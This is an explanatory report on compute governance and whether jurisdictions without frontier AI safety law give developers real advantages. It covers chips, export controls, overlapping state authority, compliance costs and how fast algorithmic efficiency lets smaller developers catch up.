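# Compute Governance and Jurisdictions Where Frontier AI Development Is Unregulated

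## What compute governance is and what counts as an unregulated jurisdiction

Compute governance is the use of control over chips and data centres to observe, permit or restrict the development of artificial intelligence. Compute means computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Training the most capable AI models takes so much of it that governments can influence the development of these models by controlling access to chips. The United States does this by limiting which foreign companies may buy advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act instead uses compute as a threshold, imposing extra duties for models whose training took more than a set amount.

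Most countries place no binding safety duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A developer can in principle take its work to a country where no law requires it to test a dangerous model, report on it or hold it back. A country that could attract developers for this reason is a regulatory haven.

Here, an "unregulated" jurisdiction, or haven, is one that places no duty on frontier AI developers that applies before something goes wrong. Developers there may still be liable afterward. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury, almost certainly applies to American frontier developers for at least some harms, with or without an AI statute. Courts in a haven may award damages too.

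### What a frontier training run takes

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. A computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output was from the target, shifts the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP.

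Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run in its public summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These are outside estimates because developers seldom publish such figures. When Epoch AI has to infer a figure from a model's test scores, its estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Training a frontier model on a few machines would take far too long. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry now uses as a yardstick, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise. At that speed, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand would need 29 days, or about three months if they averaged a third of that speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's release price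 as $34,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and power lines.

Chips differ in speed, so counting them in H100-equivalents is more accurate than a plain count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Unlike FLOP, which measure the computation used in a run, H100-equivalents measure the hardware available to do it. The unit is crude because memory and the speed of the links between chips also affect how fast a run goes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the unit to estimate China's stock, warns that operation counts alone are an incomplete measure.

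The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, so developers usually put them in one building or campus and wire them together as a single system, called a cluster. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A single run there could use at most that much at a time, and may use less because the owner can split the site among many jobs and customers.

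Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Training runs cannot get much longer. Chips and methods improve during a run, so past a certain length a developer would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, growth must come from more chips or better ones, and a developer without access to either will fall behind faster.

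### Why chips offer a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute governance. It argues that four properties of chips make control practical: outsiders can detect them in large numbers, their holder can withhold them, regulators can count them, and very few companies make them. It rates compute high on all four, and the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on none. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and each looks a little weaker when applied to a real case.

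The largest AI sites need about a gigawatt of power, more than the city of San Diego draws on average, and using that much power leaves signs that outsiders can detect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. Colour smears on the cooling fans show that they are turning, and in May 2026 cars were parked in front of a building that had just come into use. From the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips that Huawei could obtain, the researchers estimate a computing load of 170 megawatts and a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the organisation's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, though, and Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one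 underground or inside another industrial plant. They also note that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Satellite images also do not reveal what the chips are computing, so finding that out requires the operator's records.

Withholding compute works because a chip's capacity is finite and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else, whereas nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. It has more control over chips. In April 2025 it extended its export controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within earlier limits so it could keep selling to China, and later that year it partly relaxed the controls. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China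 by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

Because compute can be measured, legislators can write rules with numerical thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can calculate their own totals, but outsiders often have to estimate them. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold and 22 more that it could not confidently place below it. Ball observes that many compute thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a further stage of training after the first, and would have missed some that were plainly at the frontier.

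TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Losing access to these suppliers has limited Huawei's chip production. After US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei developed its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's.

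Ball accepts that frontier AI needs frontier compute but doubts that controlling compute will remain effective. Export controls give China a reason to build its own complete chip supply chain, and once it has one, American chip controls will no longer constrain AI development there. Ball describes how the controls began in October 2022 by denying China a narrow range of products. Chips then moved through other countries, and by January 2025 the Biden administration had written a rule covering large clusters worldwide. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, but the problem that had prompted it, advanced chips in countries other than the United States and China, remained.

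### Havens and access gaps

People who worry about unregulated jurisdictions often mean one of two things. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction whose laws impose no safety requirements on AI developers. An access gap is a place or arrangement that lets developers use advanced chips that US export law bars them from buying, usually because their headquarters or parent company is in China.

An access gap need not involve smuggling, because companies commonly rent compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use, and that Chinese companies can also rent from data centres outside China. In 2023, the US Commerce Department said it was concerned about rented computing as a way around its chip rules.

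A country's laws determine whether it is a haven, but an access gap depends on who gets to use the chips there. A country can therefore be a haven without containing an access gap, or the reverse, as two examples show.

The United Arab Emirates has no binding safety law for frontier developers. Epoch AI lists a data centre there, Stargate UAE, as owned by the Emirati company G42 and used by OpenAI, and projects that it will reach two million H100-equivalents by January 2028. OpenAI can freely buy advanced chips in the United States, so if Stargate UAE were the only large site in the Emirates, the country would be a haven without an access gap. If another Emirati operator rented advanced chips to a restricted developer, the country would also have an access gap. Calling it a haven does not imply anything about OpenAI's motives, since a developer may go to a haven for its electricity or money.

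Germany is not a haven, because it applies the AI Act, which puts binding duties on frontier developers. But the Act has no rule about who may rent chips, so a data centre in Frankfurt that rented H100s to a restricted developer would make Germany an access gap. If every German operator refused to rent to restricted developers, Germany would be neither a haven nor an access gap.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies are largely different. A safety law in the Emirates would not stop a Chinese developer from renting compute there, and an American ban on such rentals would not require OpenAI to test anything.

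### Who can claim authority over a data centre

A state needs a legal basis to intervene in what happens at a data centre abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two that international law recognises. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct on its own soil and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its territory. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If a foreign company operates a data centre, meaning that it runs the facility or sells its computing power, that company's home state can therefore also claim authority over what the company does there. Foreign operators are common. In a sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies operate 48% by investment value.

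A country can also claim jurisdiction on the basis of technology. The United States claims authority over certain foreign-made chips, wherever they go, if American technology was used to make them. On that basis it restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, although TSMC is a Taiwanese company and makes most of its chips in Taiwan.

A hypothetical data centre in state A, which has no frontier AI law, holds 100,000 H100s. A company from state B operates it, and the chips fall under state C's export law. A developer from state D rents the whole site for three months to train a model.

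State A can send inspectors or cut off the electricity, but its law contains no safety duty to enforce. State B cannot send inspectors, but it can order its company to identify the customer, keep records of the run or end the contract, and it can punish the company at home for refusing. State C may never see the building, but it can refuse to license the chips or set conditions on who may use them before they ship, and it can do so again when the operator wants its next shipment.

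These claims can conflict. State A might welcome a customer that C wants to keep out, or forbid the operator to hand over records that B demands, and the operator would then have to break one state's law. Richardson and colleagues stress that claiming jurisdiction does not in itself give a state control. The effect of an order from B or C inside the building depends on that state's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments.

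Some real sites come close to the imagined one. Epoch AI lists Nscale, a British company, as the owner of computing capacity that Microsoft uses at Sines in Portugal. The campus also uses American-designed chips, so Portugal, Britain and the United States each have some authority over it.

A developer that moves to state A escapes only the duties that A might have imposed. The claims of B and C still apply, but they may cover something else entirely. Export law like C's determines who may use a chip, so a developer that C approves could train in A under no safety duty unless B, or a country where it hopes to sell the model, imposes one. This leaves open how much that freedom is worth compared with the power, land and capital that a host state may offer anyway, whether it mostly benefits developers that already have a hundred thousand chips or can also help one that has few, and how far the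 other governments can reach into A.

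## What a jurisdiction without rules can give a frontier developer

A frontier developer needs chips, electricity, buildings, money, staff and data, and legal permission to use them. A haven's lack of an AI safety law supplies only the permission. Many would-be hosts also offer cheap power, subsidies or quick building permits, which can be mistaken for benefits of light regulation. Only the freedom from testing and reporting duties counts as the haven's value, because the developer would keep its tax break and grid connection if the host state passed a safety law.

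### Power, money, staff and data

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by a nonprofit that favoured binding rules for large models, puts the investment behind a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at almost €2 billion. AI chips make up 68% of the total, other hardware 29%, a year of staff 2% and electricity less than half a percent. These figures are projections, because no company had trained a model that large at the time. They also include the full price of the chips, although the developer can keep using them after training the model, so they understate electricity's share of spending over the chips' working life.

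A low electricity price looks like a small attraction by itself. A large supply that is available soon is worth more. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to search company reports, policy documents and press coverage for the reasons six large American firms build where they do. North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for more than 90% of projected capacity. The main attractions in those regions are renewable energy, mature grids and fibre networks, a climate that helps with cooling, and stable policy. In the Middle East, they are fiscal incentives, little competition for land and state-led investment. Texas can take on new demand fairly easily because its power system is large and varied, whereas data centres in Ireland could absorb nearly half of local generation by 2030.

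This method finds the reasons that companies and journalists give, which may differ from the real ones, and it does not separate AI safety law from other policy. But stable policy is not the same as an absence of rules, and a heavily regulated place can supply everything else on the list. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, urges the European Union to speed up data-centre permits, expand the grid and deepen its capital markets, all of which the EU could do while keeping the AI Act.

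Capital is harder for a host to provide. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Gulf states with large investment funds can contribute at this scale, but few other governments can. Investors might put more money into a company that faces no regulatory delay, but they would still want to know where its chips and customers will come from.

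A host state can offer researchers visas and low taxes, but it cannot create a research community by passing a law. It may not need one, because a developer's staff can stay at home and use a data centre in the host state over a network. Moving the staff as well would be a much bigger step, because it would mean relocating the company.

Data is different because a developer can copy it to almost any country. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* argues that high-quality data and compute now matter more than talent or new model designs, and examines how control over both is distributed across countries. A host country could open its public records to a developer, or relax its copyright and privacy laws. Either would be a legal advantage, but a country could do both and still require safety tests.

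### Who has the chips

A host state can allow chips in and may help to pay for them, but it seldom has any of its own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are American hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five makers and misses some owners. Epoch AI also does not record where the chips are, so a hyperscaler's share includes its data centres abroad.

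The companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, and Google and Meta use much of their own for advertising, search or, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

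| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These totals include inference (running finished models for users), which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million in operation on the same date, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. The five developers were therefore using roughly 38% to 50% of the world's operating compute.

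That leaves a great deal of compute outside the leading laboratories. A newcomer could in principle rent some, but it would have to outbid those laboratories. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 site (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. A developer in a haven would face the same market, and its legal freedom would help it bid only if it could turn that freedom into revenue or investment.

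### Where the chips stand and who controls them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) mapped the part of this market that any customer can rent. They distinguished three levels of national control: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the companies that supply the chips. They applied this scheme to nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Their unit of analysis was the cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose to use.

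ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of these countries the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

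Regions with AI chips are spread across more countries than the companies that run them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* counts 132 such regions, of which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Since 84 of the regions lie outside the United States and China, American or Chinese companies must run at least 78 of those 84. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the American share of AI chips above 95% and names the United States and China as the only countries with domestic suppliers.

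A haven on this map is therefore usually hosting machines that belong to someone else. American companies now sell "sovereign" computing packages to governments that worry about this, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence. A host also cannot waive the law of a supplier's home state. In 2026, according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. A host's permissive law would not have prevented this. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes the order as narrow on its face but draws the broad lesson that Washington can have any American provider's AI shut off.

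The census is a limited guide to where frontier training could happen. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which sets out the method, notes that the census records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. A region with a few hundred chips therefore counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census also omits private clusters such as Colossus.

The distribution of AI compute among countries also changes quickly. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), an earlier census based on data from October 2023, found H100s in eight American cloud regions and only one elsewhere, in the Netherlands. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions but none of the Nvidia chips the census covered. The country now hosts Stargate UAE, one of the largest sites under development. A state with money, electricity and access to American chips can become a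 host of large AI data centers within a few years.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also asked why the newest chips were in the United States. Export controls explained why China lacked them, but not why Europe and Japan did. The ten experts they interviewed suggested that Nvidia's distribution network was strongest in the United States, and that early demand from American developers had drawn in large clusters, which then attracted more demand. Neither explanation involves AI safety law. If the experts are right, a country should not expect to attract chips just by declining to regulate.

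### What freedom from rules is worth in time

Safety rules can cost a developer money, and they can cost it time. The two are comparable because a frontier developer's compute grows so fast. Suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year, and that escaping the rules saves a share *s* of the budget, all of which the developer spends on more compute. Ordinary growth would have delivered the same increase after *t* years, where gᵗ = 1 + s. The saving is therefore worth

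t = ln(1 + s) / ln(g).

If compliance costs 2% of a developer's budget and its compute grows fourfold a year, avoiding that expense puts the developer ahead by ln(1.02) / ln(4), or 0.014 of a year, which is about five days. Avoiding a rule that would make it wait three months saves the full three months.

Better figures now exist for both assumptions. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year rather than fourfold, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. With compute growing fivefold, the 2% saving equals four and a half days of growth. Growth may slow, and the same saving would then equal more days. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, and if the leading developers come to use most of it, their compute can grow no faster than the stock does.

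Two per cent also looks high for the largest models. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the estimate was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. This covered five extra staff working on internal tests for more than five months, outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a 10²⁴ FLOP model, which uses a hundredth of the compute, the share was 1.34%.

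| Compliance cost as a share of investment | Basis | Time gained at fivefold growth | Time gained at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | The Future Society, 10²⁶ FLOP model | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 1.34% | The Future Society, 10²⁴ FLOP model | 3 days | 4 days |
| 2% | Original assumption | 4.5 days | 7 days |
| 7% | A hundred times the 10²⁶ FLOP estimate | 15 days | 22 days |

The memo can be criticized because the people who wrote it wanted stricter rules and had no technical standards whose cost they could estimate. It also leaves out fines, lawsuits and products that a cautious company might never launch. The last row of the table allows for this by assuming that the memo is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even then, the money saved is worth about two or three weeks.

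Rinehart (2025) points out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that official estimates of compliance costs tend to be low. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models, which it expected to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called this a serious underestimate, and the head of a payments company, not a frontier developer, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Against OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget, the higher figure equals about five minutes of growth.

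Delay is much more expensive than any plausible amount of paperwork. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by half in three months, so a developer that had to pause for that long would need half as much compute again to catch up. A host that gets a data centre running three months sooner, through fast permits or a ready grid connection, saves the developer as much time as one that spares it a three-month safety review. A strictly regulated country can also issue fast permits.

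Current laws impose little delay of this kind. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the systemic-risk threshold, possibly before training ends. The developer can continue training. In its questions and answers on the Act's code of practice, the Commission offered to work with signatories in the first year so that their models could reach the market "without delays". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers meet the corresponding reporting duties if they already put the required information in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. They would therefore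 gain very little by leaving California to escape these duties.

Cost estimates can leave out delays, though. The Future Society's memo counts five months of internal testing for the largest model only as salaries. If a law required that testing to begin after training and finish before release, it would add a significant delay, even though the salaries would still be trivial. Developers can avoid much of the delay by testing during training, and they test their models even without such a law.

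The value of a jurisdiction without rules also depends on whether the developer is avoiding a ban on training or a ban on release. A ban on training stops work on the model, while a ban on release lets the developer use the model internally and train the next one but costs it revenue. The lost sales could be very large for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yet a haven offers less protection against a ban on release. If the ban applies to sales in a large market, a developer that trains elsewhere must still obey it or give up that market.

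### Why permission favours developers with resources

Legal permission determines how much of its resources a developer may use, so it is worth more to a developer that has more. If a rule idled all of a developer's chips for three months of every year, a developer with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could move to a haven and regain the equivalent of about 436,000 running for a full year. A developer with a thousand would regain 250, and one with none would gain nothing. The first two would gain the same proportion, but the absolute gap in their usable compute would grow.

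Compute thresholds strengthen this effect because they exempt most small developers at home. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run at that threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up. A company that cannot afford the run already has at home all the permission a haven could give it, unless more efficient methods let it do dangerous work below the threshold.

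Fixed costs, however, are a larger burden on smaller projects. The same evaluation team takes up more of a smaller budget, which is why The Future Society's percentages rise from 0.07% to 1.34% as the model shrinks. A smaller developer subject to the rules could therefore save a larger share of its budget by leaving. But the 10²⁴ FLOP project in The Future Society's memo still required an investment of €61 million, and escaping the rules would have gained it three days. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, who formerly worked on policy research at OpenAI, considers compliance with the EU code feasible for big companies but warns that badly aimed duties could still distract them from more pressing risks.

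### When permission becomes scarce

The argument that havens have little value depends on rules like today's, which mostly require developers to test, document and disclose. Under such rules, permission to develop frontier AI is worth little because nearly every jurisdiction grants it. Stricter rules would make havens more valuable. If the main AI powers required a licence that took six months to obtain, a developer in a haven could more than double its training compute while its rivals waited. A one-year pause on larger runs would let it increase that compute fivefold, provided it could get the chips.

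A cap on training compute would have a still larger effect, because it would stop the frontier from moving. A haven with a fixed stock of chips normally falls behind as other countries install more, but under a cap its existing stock may be enough to lead. A site with two million H100-equivalents, the projected size of Stargate UAE, could perform about 10²⁸ operations in three months at a third of peak speed. If other countries held their developers to 10²⁷, a developer using that site could exceed the limit tenfold in a single run without importing another chip, so the site's legal status would be worth more than any subsidy.

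This is a serious reply. A haven becomes more valuable as rules elsewhere get stricter, so its value cannot be judged from present compliance costs. But stricter rules do not spread the benefit more widely. An exemption from the cap helps only a developer with enough chips to exceed it, and at these sizes only a handful of companies or states have that many.

A haven's value to developers also depends on which governments impose the limit. If the EU acted alone, developers would have little reason to look for a small haven, since the United States already has the leading laboratories, large clusters and plenty of capital. If the United States imposed the limit, a haven would be far more attractive, but the US government would have the strongest reason to close it and would have authority over the companies that supply most of its chips and probably run its data centres. It would have much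 less control over chips already installed under a local operator, so a haven that had built up a stock of these before the limit took effect would be the hardest to close.

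## Whether developers with little computing power gain from a haven

A haven has little to offer small developers if building a dangerous model takes an enormous cluster. But training methods improve every year, and a capability that takes tens of thousands of chips today may later take a few dozen. A small developer in a haven could then build a dangerous model without having to test it or tell anyone about it. How much this matters depends on how long the developer would have to wait and whether it could do the same outside the haven.

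### Effective compute and the length of the wait

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a developer who adopts it has three times the effective compute on the same chips.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a small developer can manage 10²³, a thousandth as much. That is about 20 H100s running for three months at a third of peak speed. If efficiency triples every year and the developer never buys another chip, it reaches the capability after *t* years, where 3ᵗ = 1,000. So

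t = ln(1000) / ln(3),

which is about 6.3 years.

The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put the rate at 2.1-fold a year for large models. For very small models, it found a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

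MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives much higher figures in its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post combines estimates of training compute with test scores to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score has fallen. The median is a 16-fold drop per year, and the weighted average is 60-fold. The post forecasts a drop of about 20-fold over the following year.

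| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold at most | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, very small models | at least 16 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, large models | 9.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.7 years |
| 3-fold | Original assumption | 6.3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, author's expectation | 2.3 years |
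| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years |

The lower estimates mostly concern pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The higher ones cover everything a latecomer can use to match an old score, including later stages of training and the outputs of stronger models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought that 60-fold was too high an estimate for catching up but that threefold was too low, for this reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. A two-year wait is therefore possible, though it would probably require the outputs of stronger models.

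Each of these waits is the time needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 25,000-fold in 6.3 years. The small developer would reach a level that the leaders had passed six years earlier.

This calculation does not depend on a haven, because published methods are also available to developers in regulated countries. A run of 10²³ FLOP is also far below the thresholds in the AI Act and California's law, so the developer could avoid those duties without moving, which is a problem for the thresholds. A haven would help the developer only if its home country regulated much smaller runs. Even then, avoiding a three-month review would shorten a wait of years by only that much.

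### Why the largest developers stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs do not by themselves end the leaders' advantage. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could then train such a classifier, but anyone who could spend $1,000 could train a better one.

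In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of compute f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices. Training methods then turn that compute into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the largest investors can reach new levels of performance, because the same amount of money buys more. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described both effects for training data.

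Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the largest developers and spread later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use that time to prepare defences. In some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

In the basic model, all developers get the same improvements in efficiency. In practice, leaders keep some methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, so their lead may grow. The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling, because leaders who reach it cannot improve further. It can also disappear suddenly if a leader publishes its AI model's parameters.

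### Whether small developers get the same gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption of equal gains. They tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold total efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

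All the tested changes, including the switch from an LSTM, an older type of network, together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other improvements in data, text encoding and model structure raised the total to about 76. That left a gap of at least 290-fold.

They attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained both types of network at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could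 reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

This is a long extrapolation from tiny models. The LSTM results also depend on how well the researchers tuned an architecture that few people still study, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Although their exact multipliers are uncertain, the experiments are more direct evidence than the work of Ho and colleagues, who judged improvements that grow with scale to be negligible. Ho and colleagues inferred this from past models, in which compute and methods had improved together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

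The bottom estimate of 1.5-fold a year is too pessimistic for the small developer in the example. Its 10²³ FLOP is well above the 2023 level, so it can already use the improvements that produced gains at that scale. It would have difficulty with future improvements if they produce gains only at scales it cannot reach.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the experimental result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If so, researchers with few chips might find methods that suit small runs. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would out-invent the leaders. AI laboratories use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and a laboratory with little compute can test fewer ideas. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty,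 produced many of the most important recent methods.

### Whether small budgets catch up in the end

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, are more hopeful about small developers, though the two papers share a lead author. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 per model, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

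They measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Loss falls as effective compute *C* rises, but ever more slowly:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The last term is error that no amount of compute removes. Both developers' losses approach this minimum, so the leader's advantage in loss first grows and then shrinks. With these numbers, the advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and takes roughly six more years to fall by half. Under an older version of the scaling law, it peaks at about ten years.

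The calculation assumes that the meek developer gets the full 2.8-fold improvement in algorithms, but the experiments on scale cast doubt on this. If it got only a 1.5-fold improvement while the leader still got 2.8-fold, the leader's advantage would peak nearly twice as high. It would fall to half that peak in about year 13 instead of year 9. So if algorithmic progress depends on scale, the meek developer would catch up more slowly, but it would still catch up eventually, at least as measured by loss.

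Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models with a low price per use had been closing in on the best models overall. But a model that is cheap to run may have come from an expensive training programme, so this is weak evidence about developers with small training budgets. With model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

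Loss may also be the wrong measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a developer with little computing power catches up with the leader depends on the measure. If a score has an upper limit, the gap between them eventually vanishes. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the score grows extremely slowly with computing power C, more slowly than log(log C).

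Their example is two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so after some years a cheap model will do nearly as well as an expensive one for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and the expensive model keeps its advantage there. Chess follows the first pattern, since a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion even though the strongest programs are still improving.

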